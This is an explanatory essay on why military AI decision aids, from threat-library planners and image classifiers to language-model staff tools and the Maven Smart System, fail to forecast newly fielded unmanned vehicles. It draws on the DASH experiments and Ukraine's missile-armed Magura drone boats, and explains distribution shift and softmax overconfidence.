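# Why military AI cannot predict a newly fielded unmanned vehicle, and how quickly it can learn

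## What military decision aids do and where their knowledge of enemy vehicles comes from

A military decision aid is software that forecasts, assesses or recommends for a commander, who still makes the decision. Armed forces use such aids to find targets, match weapons to them, plan missions and summarise reports, and most of these jobs need some figure for what the enemy's equipment can do. For example, a commander's scouts might photograph a drone that nobody on the staff recognises, and the commander might ask the aid whether it can strike a fuel depot 250 km behind the front. The aid has to compute its answer from a stored table, patterns learned from old data, or text about other drones. Each of these sources fails in a different way when it contains nothing about the new drone.

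The drone is a platform, meaning a vehicle that carries sensors or weapons. The platforms of interest here are mostly unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. A variant is a version of a platform that differs in engine, payload, software or tactics, and two variants can look identical in a photograph. A drone's strike range depends on whether it has to return and what weapons it carries. A drone that can fly 400 km in total can hit a target 400 km away by diving into it. If it has to come home, it can fly out less than 200 km, though any missile it releases adds its own range. The aid therefore needs several facts about the drone to draw its strike range on a map. It needs that range before it can propose a course of action, which is a candidate plan that states which forces do what, where and when.

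### Planners that read a threat library

The decision aids that are easiest to inspect use a threat library, which is a file of known enemy equipment and its measured or estimated characteristics, such as speed, range, sensors and munitions. Intelligence analysts fill in the entries. The aid takes the identity and position of each enemy platform, the terrain and the state of friendly forces, looks up the relevant entries, and returns a range circle, a choice of weapon or a ranked list of courses of action. An officer who doubts the result can trace it to the entries it came from.

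When the entry is missing, designers can have the planner stop and report the gap, leave the drone out of the calculation, which amounts to treating it as harmless, or let an operator choose a stand-in. Under time pressure, the stand-in is the tempting option. If the operator picks a look-alike with a range of 200 km, the depot falls 50 km outside the circle, and the software treats it as safe in every plan it ranks. Unless someone has marked the stand-in, its circle looks the same on the screen as one based on years of measurement.

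Other calculations also use the borrowed number. If one interceptor brings the drone down with probability p, and the shots are independent, then n interceptors succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the look-alike's entry gives p = 0.5 and the commander wants at least a 90% chance of success, the planner assigns four interceptors, which gives about 94%. But if the new drone is faster and the true p is 0.2, the same four interceptors have a 59% chance, even though the software's arithmetic is correct.

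### Models trained on past data

Other aids learn from examples instead of consulting a table. Engineers collect labelled images of vehicles, radar tracks or records of earlier engagements, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit these examples. Given a new image or track, the trained model returns a label, a predicted movement or a score, often with a confidence figure. Its knowledge of enemy equipment is spread across its parameters, so an analyst cannot inspect the model and see that the new drone is missing. A classifier built with ten vehicle types and no "unknown" option will label an eleventh type as one of those ten.

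*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the classic example of an image classifier trained on pictures of winter or European scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the training data and the data a system meets in use. According to the study, the classifier's confidence figure offers little protection because it can be high even when the label is wrong, and engineers generally still lack tools that automatically detect such failures and warn the operator.

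Models that learn from games or simulated battles instead of historical records have a related weakness. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a study from the research organisation RAND, observed that game-playing algorithms reach superhuman performance by exploiting regularity, which nature and the adversary break in military tasks. A bishop moves the same way in every game of chess, but a military opponent can field a new drone that was not in the games or simulations the model learned from.

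### Language-model staff tools

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Military staff give it a question in ordinary language, usually with documents retrieved by a search step, and it returns a summary, an answer or a draft plan. Its facts about enemy equipment therefore come from both the training text and the retrieved documents, and readers often cannot tell from the output which of them supplied a given number.

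The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports an interview that shows what military staffs want from such tools. An official of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, described one tool that summarised diplomatic cables likely to affect basing and overflight. Another summarised the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a task the official estimated had taken four to five person-hours. Both tools summarise information that somebody has already recorded, which is the easier case for such tools.

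When someone asks such a tool about the unfamiliar drone, the search step may find nothing, or may find a report on a similar drone. Designers can instruct the model to answer only from retrieved documents, and a tool that follows this instruction will reply that no document covers the question. Without the instruction, or if the model fails to follow it, the answer comes from whatever the training text contained about drones of the same general shape. A hallucination, which is a false statement that a language model produces in the same tone as a true one, is hard to catch here because a false flight range can still be plausible for a drone of that size.

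### The Maven Smart System

A fielded system can combine a stored knowledge base, trained detectors and a language model. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, lists satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports among Maven's inputs. The software flags possible threats and targets in this data, such as enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Maven grew out of a programme that began in 2017 with the labelling of drone imagery, and according to the same report it also uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic.

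According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a system of this class merges sensor reports, imagery, weather, logistics data, orders and social media into a continuously updated knowledge base, then draws from it what each user needs. An air defender gets a list of airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units able to intercept them. A senior commander gets unusual patterns in the adversary's behaviour. Users build their own displays, share the knowledge base with other commands, and pass decisions on without retyping them. For example, once a human approves, Maven sends target data and fire orders to artillery units.

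The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to the CSET study, the system had become central to the corps' targeting, and 20 people did work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The study reports 20,000 active users in 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands on 1 October, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Officials told Terrill that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

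Harper reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That rate, about 340 targets a day, does not measure how often the software identified objects correctly, let alone how well it could forecast the behaviour of a vehicle outside its records.

The CSET study treats missing data as the main obstacle to wider use of decision aids, but the data it describes is about friendly forces. Its two case studies, ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes, depend on information such as stocks of shells, pilots' qualifications and the availability of tanker aircraft. All of this exists somewhere in the US military, often in one unit's spreadsheet, so the remedy is to collect it. Collecting data from American units would not provide the range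 of an enemy drone that nobody has measured.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three tests of the plans that such software produces, under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Press reports sometimes call the tests wargames, but they took place inside a simulation. A simulation is a computer model of combat that runs from stated assumptions about each platform, so a drone with an assumed range of 200 km never flies farther than that. In a wargame, people, sometimes with software, play opposing sides and respond to each other, so one side can do something the designers did not foresee. The published accounts of DASH describe officers and software solving problems in a simulated battle, and mention no human opponent who adapted to the solutions.

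DASH-1, held in spring 2025, dealt with the first step of battle management, which is deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object. Four companies and an Air Force coding team built prototypes alongside American and Canadian air battle managers. The battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with human error. Because the battle managers used the software second, practice may explain part of the gain.

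DASH-2 followed in the summer, with six companies and the Air Force's own team. They had two weeks to write software that would pick the best available weapon for an identified target. According to figures from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced about ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

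Some of the machine's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports the general's example of a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on par with human performance and adds that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if the humans' plans were often unworkable too. The release does not say whose tool had the 70% rate, but two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and at that rate an officer would have to find 1,800 bad ones in a batch of 6,000.

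In the cloud example, the programmers had left out a rule, even though weather and the limits of infrared seekers are well understood. More coding time can fix that kind of error, but it does not supply a missing fact about the target. A year later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still thought AI tools were unlikely to choose weapons for targets reliably without experienced people.

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, human teams and software tools had to produce complete courses of action across air, sea, space and cyberspace. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the software took less than a minute. Human teams typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. This compares the best machine with typical human performance, and the official account gives no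 viability figure for the other tools.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, described other conditions that favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave people with mostly Air Force training an hour to solve problems outside their field, including protecting a drifting Navy vessel. Both the humans and the software received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of statistics on missiles, jammers and other equipment, with the probability that each would defeat a given target. Under pressure, the humans often forgot or misremembered these figures, whereas "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company behind the 97% result had also normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text into a form its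 tool could process.

Every participant in DASH-3 faced an unfamiliar scenario but received a small library that already contained unclassified approximations of the real values. The Air Force team saw no hallucinations, and Breaking Defense points out that tying a model to a human-verified dataset is a well-attested way to prevent them. So the 97% is good evidence that software can combine known facts quickly and without forgetting any. Even so, Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

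A follow-on experiment in May 2026, MASH, chained the three functions together, feeding the output of one company's tool into the next. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could complete five or six with the tool. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Chaining saves time, but a wrong range accepted at the first step carries through to the weapon choice and the final plan, where it is harder to see.

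None of these accounts of DASH and MASH, official or journalistic, reports a test on an unfamiliar enemy vehicle. For DASH-2, The War Zone notes that the Air Force did not describe the kinds of targets. The closest reported case is a DASH-3 problem in which planners had to arrange the gathering of intelligence on an anomalous electromagnetic signal. That problem called for a way to find out about an unknown object, not a prediction of what the object could do. A direct test would be easy to run. Testers could delete one enemy vehicle's figures from the briefing spreadsheets, leave the vehicle in the scenario, and record which tools report the gap and which return a plan anyway.

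## Why a new unmanned vehicle arrives without data

The organisers of DASH-3 could fill their spreadsheets because somebody had already measured or estimated every missile and jammer in them, but nobody has done so for a drone that first appears this week. Observers can't record how a vehicle behaves until it operates, and its owners may be hiding what it can do. Even when one agency has a useful figure, that figure may never reach the software that would use it.

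### No record before the first use

Until a drone flies within view of an opponent's sensors, the opponent's analysts have only indirect evidence, such as a sales brochure, a photograph from an arms fair or an agent's report. A brochure might claim a range of 500 km without giving the payload, and the seller has a reason to exaggerate.

*Simulating the Skies* (Grimes, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes the records that American analysts use once a threat has appeared. Event Target Files are recordings of raw sensor data, mainly radar returns, from a single event, and intelligence agencies extract the useful information from them. Infrared satellites add brief heat signatures. Both are snapshots, so if a radar tracks a drone flying at a steady 160 km/h for four minutes, analysts learn that it can fly at that speed, but not its top speed, how much fuel it had left or whether it was going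 to return.

A workshop can assemble a small drone indoors, so the first outsiders to see it fly may be the people it attacks. Large weapons are easier to detect in advance. A shipyard needs years to build a destroyer, and satellites can photograph the hull during that time.

### Capabilities held back for wartime

Even when analysts have watched a vehicle for years, secrecy can leave gaps in what they know about it. In an older manual on electronic warfare, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff define "wartime reserve modes" as characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, radios, weapons and other systems that work best if enemy commanders do not know about them, or misunderstand them, before they are used. Because an enemy who knew about these modes in advance could exploit or neutralise them, militaries save them for war or emergencies. According to the manual, opponents "seldom, if ever"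 intercept them earlier. The Joint Chiefs kept the definition in their 2020 doctrine.

Suppose a drone has flown in peacetime exercises for years with a radio link on one frequency band. Analysts have recorded the band, and the staff's tables give a certain jammer an 80% chance of cutting the link. On the first day of the war, the operators switch to a reserved band. The 80% estimate no longer applies, even though the old measurement is still accurate. Rohde & Schwarz's *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems* describes the same problem with radars and other emitters that can change their frequencies, pulse intervals or hopping patterns, so that the new signal matches no entry in the threat library. The company sells test equipment for such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the mismatch follows from how a library lookup works, which is by comparing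 new signals with recorded ones.

Owners reveal some of their weapons, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. According to Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), revealing a secret capability can frighten an opponent or reassure an ally, but it also gives the opponent time to find a countermeasure. They suggest that governments should hide a capability if it is irreplaceable and easy to counter, but can show it if it is replaceable and the adversary is likely to respond slowly.

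Their examples come from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command and control. The Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and changing the radio procedures would have been expensive for a slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy. According to the summary of Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, states are more likely to signal a capability when someone could duplicate it anyway and when they doubt that the adversary can respond.

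By this reasoning, a new drone's library entry may well have good photographs but nothing on the features that would decide an engagement. Green and Long point out that most weapons still work after the enemy learns about them. This is usually true of a drone's airframe, so the owner loses little by showing it at a parade or press event. A reserved radio band, or a missile that pilots could avoid by keeping their distance, is much less useful once the other side knows about it. This stretches a theory built on submarines and codebreaking to much cheaper equipment, and a country that wants to export its drones may publish more than the theory predicts.

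An owner can also reveal part of the truth. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) argues that a state can demonstrate what a weapon does while withholding the technical data behind it. He recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns openly on deck and looked more formidable than American ships, whose superior missiles sat in silos inside the hull. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state can use partial disclosure to get competitors to spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently went further in the 1980s and fed Soviet intelligence misleading details about stealth aircraft.

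A false figure planted in a threat library is worse for planning software than an empty field, because designers can make the software stop at an empty field but not at a false entry that looks like all the others.

### Records that never reach the model

Sometimes the data exists but is not available to the model. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2025) lists classification barriers, collection problems, corrupted data, legal limits and spoofing among the reasons analysts often lack enough data to avoid a surprise. Classification is a particular problem for machine learning. A developer without clearance cannot train a model on secret files, and a model trained on them may itself need protection because its answers could disclose their contents.

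According to Green and Long, the most sensitive American programmes are open only to people on a short access list. A few Pentagon officials can see all of the department's programmes, but even they may not have access to those of the intelligence agencies, and many intelligence officials may likewise lack access to the Pentagon's. Very few people routinely see both American and adversary secret capabilities in full, and those who do are busy. In classified wargames, participants without access have to take some American capabilities on trust, and one wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A decision aid that runs on an ordinary headquarters network is unlikely to have better access than these players, who hold security clearances.

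Incompatible formats can also keep existing data from being used. A ship's radar might log a drone's speed in knots under a track number, while an army unit's video of the same drone is on a laptop under a nickname. Unless someone connects the two files, the speed and the video can't be used together to identify the drone. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari 2026), a University of Turku dissertation based on six publications, concludes that the availability and quality of data, and the infrastructure for moving it, limit military AI more than the algorithms do. In one of the studies, models for reading sonar images failed because the sensor data was poor. Vasankari's work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, found that the results did not carry over to real use because there were too few realistic simulators and too little operational data.

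Vasankari proposes federated learning as part of the remedy. Each organisation trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model's parameters, so the records stay where they are. That could help when one ally has tracked a drone and another has not, but not when no ally has seen it.

### What changes without a crew

The causes so far also apply to crewed weapons, but removing the crew makes forecasting harder. Enemy analysts can infer some of an aircraft's limits from the fact that it carries a pilot. It normally has to keep enough fuel to bring the pilot home, it cannot turn so sharply that the pilot loses consciousness, and it cannot stay up longer than a human can work. Without a pilot, the analysts have to learn each of these limits from the machine itself.

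Unmanned vehicles also tend to have payloads that their owners can swap. If the builders of a hypothetical drone that burns 5 kg of fuel an hour at 150 km/h replaced 10 kg of explosive with 10 kg of fuel, it could fly for two more hours and 300 km farther. Its take-off weight and its outline in a photograph would stay the same. Commercial parts make changes easier, because a builder who buys motors, cameras and radios on the civilian market can switch suppliers between batches.

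A software update can change a vehicle without changing its hardware. It can move the radio link to another band, give the drone a new route-finding method, or let it continue to its target after a jammer has cut the link. None of this shows on camera until the drone behaves differently in the air. Grimes and colleagues also suggest that attackers' AI controllers may choose tactics in real time, in which case two flights of the same variant might have little in common.

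A drone with three engine options, four payloads, two radio links and five software versions has 120 possible variants (3 × 4 × 2 × 5). Thirty good radar recordings would leave at least 90 of them unrecorded. Grimes and colleagues describe this problem in air defence, where sensors produce terabytes of data a day but analysts still know little about each threat. Drone configurations are too numerous and disappear too fast for anyone to build a well-defined model of each.

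### Weeks to alter, months to accredit

Even after analysts get data on a new drone, a formal model of it takes time. Grimes and colleagues describe the traditional American cycle, in which intelligence agencies supply the inputs and engineers build a model from the known features, then calibrate it against flight-test data. The model then goes through accreditation, the official process of approving it for use. Accreditation usually involves several contractors and government offices, and often takes many rounds over months before the model reaches the people who run simulations. An opponent can alter a drone within weeks by changing its payload, swapping components or trying new electronic countermeasures. If accreditation takes six months and the opponent makes a change every six weeks, the model is four changes behind on the day it is released.

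All five authors work for Intuitive Research and Technology Corporation, a defence contractor in Alabama, and their paper presents the company's own simulation, STARS, as part of the solution, so they have a commercial reason to describe the existing process as too slow. They also have direct experience of that process, since Robin Grimes leads modelling and simulation for the Army's Sentinel A4 radar. The paper gives no timings for any particular drone or accreditation, so "weeks" and "months" are best read as experienced practitioners' estimates.

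The comparison also sometimes overstates the harm from the delay. A new camera may barely change a drone's speed and radar return, in which case the accredited model remains useful. Accreditation also guards against a wrong model that everyone trusts, which can do more damage than a missing one. In the meantime, analysts could send out an estimate labeled as provisional, provided that the planning software keeps the label. The look-alike drone with a 200 km range in the fuel depot example shows what happens when the label is lost.

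### The naval drones that shot at aircraft

Ukraine's Magura V5, an unmanned boat 5.5 m long, was already well known when it acquired anti-aircraft missiles. Ukraine's military intelligence service, known as GUR or HUR, launched one in front of journalists on 13 April 2024, according to a photo caption in The Kyiv Independent. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Is Adding Anti-Aircraft Missiles to its Suicide Drones* (2024) noted that the type had damaged or sunk several Russian warships over the previous year. A threat library could have included a well-supported entry describing it as a small boat that carries explosives into ships. Nothing in the public record of the boat had suggested that it could hit an aircraft, so helicopters looked like a safe way to hunt it.

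On 6 May 2024 Russian media released footage of a Ka-29 helicopter attacking one of these boats. Militarnyi's *Ukraine uses naval drones with anti-aircraft missiles* reported that a structure on the boat resembled an R-73, a short-range Soviet air-to-air missile. The R-73 has its own heat seeker, so the boat does not need a radar to guide it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian Magura drones equipped with anti-aircraft missiles* (2024) reports a Russian claim that one of the missiles was missing, and that the boat had apparently fired it at a Mi-8 helicopter and missed. The Ka-29 then destroyed the boat, apparently with gunfire, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Claims Its Drone Boat Shot Down A Russian Mi-8 Helicopter*. Holmes argued that a weapon kept in complete secrecy tends to underperform because its users never get realistic practice. A miss on the first shot would fit his argument, though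 one shot is very little evidence.

GUR announced the missiles on 17 June, six weeks after the footage appeared. The commander of Group 13, which operates the boats, called them a serious challenge for Russian aircraft in the region, The Kyiv Independent reported. The timing fits Green and Long's reasoning. Russia already had film of the launcher, so GUR had less to hide, and an announcement could still make pilots more cautious.

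Outside analysts could now put a rough upper limit on the threat. The EurAsian Times gives the R-73 a range of about 30 to 40 km, but also quotes the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, who expected the boat's sensors to limit the missile to a much shorter range. Sutton noted that the missiles seemed to sit on ordinary aircraft rails, mounted upside down at a fixed angle. A missile launched from a boat also lacks the height and speed that a fighter would give it.

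The first claimed kills came on 31 December 2024, almost eight months after the footage. GUR first said its boats had destroyed one Mi-8 and damaged another helicopter, then two days later raised the claim to two destroyed and a third damaged. European Security & Defence (2025) reports that GUR's infrared video shows missiles hitting at least one Mi-8-type helicopter, which crashes into the sea. So Russian helicopters were still flying within range of the boats' missiles months after Russian cameras had recorded them. Perhaps the warning never reached the crews, perhaps their commanders knew about it and accepted the risk, or perhaps the reported miss in May had made the weapon look harmless.

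In January 2025, GUR began fitting a different missile, the American AIM-9, to a newer boat, the Magura V7, according to Chase Tactical's *Ukraine Downs Two Russian Fighter Jets Using Drone Boats*, which relays an interview in The War Zone. GUR's chief, Kyrylo Budanov, described the V7 as an upgraded V5 but declined to give the differences. GUR says these boats shot down a Russian Su-30 fighter near Novorossiysk on 2 May 2025. If the reports were accurate, this was the first time a naval drone had destroyed a combat aircraft, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in historic strike* (2025). Budanov claimed two Su-30s in *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats*, but The War Zone, which published the article, could not independently verify the claim. Janes found Russian Telegram posts that agreed with GUR about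 the first aircraft, but described the second only as a reported loss.

Janes identified the missile as the AIM-9M, a variant from the late 1980s. In June, however, Budanov said the boats had used the AIM-9X, which the US military adopted in 2003, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Magura V7 Drones Used AIM-9X Missiles to Destroy Russian Su-30 Jet*. If he was right, anyone who had entered the AIM-9M's figures in a library had been planning against the wrong missile for a month.

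No Russian forecast from before May 2024 is public, so we cannot know what Russian staffs or their software predicted. The footage disproved any forecast that treated the boat as a danger only to ships. If at least one of the two claims from May 2025 is true, any forecast that placed fast jets out of the boat's reach was also wrong. The evidence that the boat was armed with missiles is stronger than the evidence that it shot down aircraft. Russian media, which had no motive to flatter Ukraine, published the first pictures of the missiles, whereas most of the claims about shot-down aircraft come from the service that operates the boats.

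### Whether war is poor in usable data

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give a general reason to expect gaps like these. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information from the information available. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as whether protecting a fuel depot is worth four interceptors. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the things that make it useful, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. The summary of their longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021), identifies these complements as quality data and clear judgment, and warns that they may not be as available in war as in commerce.

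In their 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by whether data is plentiful and whether people can define the judgment in advance. Logistics has plenty of data and clear goals, so machines do well there. Strategy has neither, so people keep the advantage. Forecasting a new drone's range has a clear goal but almost no data. They call this combination "automation risk" because a machine with a precise objective will keep producing answers even when it has little basis for them, and they give a targeting error as an example.

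Goldfarb and Lindsay's condition is that data be relevant, unbiased and free of enemy manipulation, as well as plentiful. The growth in military data since 2020 does not by itself meet that condition. Ukraine now runs a platform for sharing battlefield data with developers, and Maven processes millions of pages of text a day, but a million videos of last year's drones may contain nothing relevant to this year's engine. Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim is weaker as a statement about every military task, because their essay argues from economics and history and does not measure how much usable data any particular task has. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how large the error will be for a given drone.

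### How much known parts can tell

However, most new vehicles are built largely from existing parts, because designing new engines, airframes and weapons is slow and expensive. The armed Magura combined a boat that Russia had fought against for months with a missile that Russia itself uses, and the V7 was an upgrade of the V5. If the decision aid has no entry for a vehicle, it may still have entries for its parts.

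This makes the problem of the 120 variants much smaller. If speed and range depend mainly on the engine and the payload, there are only 3 × 4 = 12 combinations to estimate, and the thirty recordings could cover all of them. Analysts who recognise an engine can also look up its fuel consumption and estimate the space for fuel from a photograph. That would give them an upper limit on the drone's range before they had observed any of its missions.

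The Magura case supports the reply for the period after the first sighting. Within weeks, analysts with no access to the boat could name the missile, count the rails and set an upper limit of 40 km on the missile's range. But that limit was based on firing the missile from an aircraft, and its actual range from the boat depended on sensors and a launch arrangement that nobody outside the programme had measured. Analysts also have to identify the part correctly, and if Budanov's later statement is right, the first reports on the V7 named the wrong variant of the AIM-9.

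Known parts helped much less before the sighting. A library with 20 types of boat and 15 types of missile gives 300 possible pairs, and an aid that warned about all of them would be no use to a helicopter crew deciding whether to attack. To single out the Magura with an R-73, the aid would have needed information suggesting that pair was more likely than the others, which a table of speeds and ranges does not provide. Software and reserved radio modes are even harder to predict, because there may be no visible part to recognise.

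For the drone near the fuel depot, recognising the engine might narrow the estimated range to between 180 and 450 km. The depot is 250 km behind the front, so the aid still could not determine whether the drone can reach it. The aid could report to the commander that the depot may be within range, depending on how much of the payload space holds fuel.

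## How a trained model fails on a vehicle it has never seen

Analysts gave the drone near the fuel depot a wide range estimate, 180 to 450 km, because they knew it was a new type. A trained classifier usually doesn't check whether a vehicle is a new type. It returns one of the labels it learned, and the planning software then uses that label's range as though an analyst had entered it.

Engineers normally build such models on the assumption that conditions will not change. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that most guarantees in statistical learning depend on it. Formally, the assumption is that the training examples and the later ones all come independently from one fixed probability distribution. For drones, this would mean that next month's flights are a random draw from last year's mix of types, built the same way and recorded by the same sensors.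 A newly fielded drone breaks the assumption because it was not in that mix.

### Forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift, the mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, takes several forms. To tell them apart, it helps to separate the sensor's record, such as an image or radar track, from what the staff want to know, such as the drone's type or whether it can reach a depot 250 km away.

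Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the kinds of records a model receives change but the right answer for any given record stays the same. For example, a classifier trained mostly on side views of a drone might receive overhead views of the same type of drone. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Air Force, shifts often build up slowly, as when dirt collects on a sensor, and even a sensor software update can cause one.

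The mix of types can also change. Suppose that 90% of the drones in the training records were scouts and 10% were attack drones, and that 80% of attack drones but only 20% of scouts fly low and straight. A drone on a low, straight path then has a 31% chance of being an attack drone (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)). If the enemy starts sending equal numbers of both, that chance rises to 80%, even though each type flies as before. A model that still uses the old mix will underestimate the danger.

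Concept shift, a change in what a given record implies, is harder to deal with. When builders replace a drone's explosive with fuel, it looks the same but flies farther. The range the model learned to associate with that appearance is now wrong, and no number of additional pictures will reveal the error.

Finally, the model's possible answers may not include the right one. For example, a classifier built for ten vehicle types has no label for an eleventh.

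One vehicle can combine several of these changes. When Ukraine put missiles on the Magura V5, the launch rails changed its outline, and the boat's presence no longer meant that helicopters were safe.

Engineers can correct for a new mix of types by counting recent sightings, and often for a new camera angle by collecting more pictures of known drones. To correct for a changed relation or a new type, they need observations of how the new drone performs, which the staff lack.

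### From an unfamiliar drone to a wrong range

Suppose engineers have trained a classifier on a quadcopter, a propeller-driven attack drone and a jet-powered drone. For each image, the model computes a score for every type, then converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the scores, the share for type k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

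The model always divides 100% confidence among the types it knows, leaving nothing for "none of these". If the new drone's image produces scores of 2 for the quadcopter, 6 for the attack drone and 1 for the jet, the model labels it an attack drone with 98% confidence. Scores of −4, 0 and −5 give the same 98%, although all are lower, because only the gaps between scores matter. A drone that matches every known type poorly can therefore get the same confidence as one that matches its type well.

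Confidence can even rise as the drone gets stranger. Take a simpler model that separates scouts, which fly at about 100 km/h, from attack drones, which fly at about 180 km/h. It computes the probability of an attack drone as

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.1 × (v − 140))]

where v is the speed in km/h. At 180 km/h the answer is 98%. At 500 km/h, far beyond anything in the training data, it is 100% to more than ten decimal places. The formula depends on how far the drone lies from the boundary between the two known types, and it has no term for how far the drone lies from both of them.

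The planner then looks up the highest-scoring label in the threat library. Suppose the entry for the attack drone lists a range of 200 km, a speed of 160 km/h and a warhead type. The planner uses all three for the new drone, so the depot at 250 km falls outside the range circle. The same thing happened when an operator picked the look-alike by hand, but here no person made a choice that an officer could question.

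The label can also override better evidence. If a radar has just tracked the new drone at 240 km/h, a planner that reads speed from the library will still use 160 km/h. For a target 150 km away, it will predict 56 minutes of warning when the defenders have fewer than 38.

Engineers can add an "other" label and train the model to apply it to a collection of miscellaneous objects. That helps if the new drone resembles something in the collection. If it looks more like the attack drone than like the birds, balloons and light aircraft filed under "other", the model still gives it the attack drone's label.

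### The Air Force's 2021 targeting test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test in which a targeting AI was far more confident than accurate, although the target was apparently not a new type. The military news site Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Later retellings, such as Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, are based on that report.

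According to Simpson, an experimental target-recognition program first received slanted views from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent". The 90% in the headline was, by Simpson's account, the program's own confidence, not an accuracy that testers had measured earlier. At that confidence, the program should have been wrong about 10 times in 100, but it was wrong about 75 times.

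Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness appears when the training data contains too much from one viewpoint and too little from others. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but it is much harder to get photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle.

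The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which mattered most, and Defense One doesn't report the number of images. The program was also experimental and is now almost five years old, so its 25% accuracy is no guide to how current detectors perform. But the test involved only changed inputs, which are a milder problem than a new type of vehicle, and even then the program's confidence was no warning of its errors.

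### How quickly training data goes out of date

A model can lose accuracy even where data is plentiful. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found distributional shift in standard datasets for detecting computer network intrusions and identifying malware. It also found that the recency of the data matters as well as its quality. But if engineers discard old records that mislead the model, they have fewer examples to train on, which limits the accuracy the model can reach.

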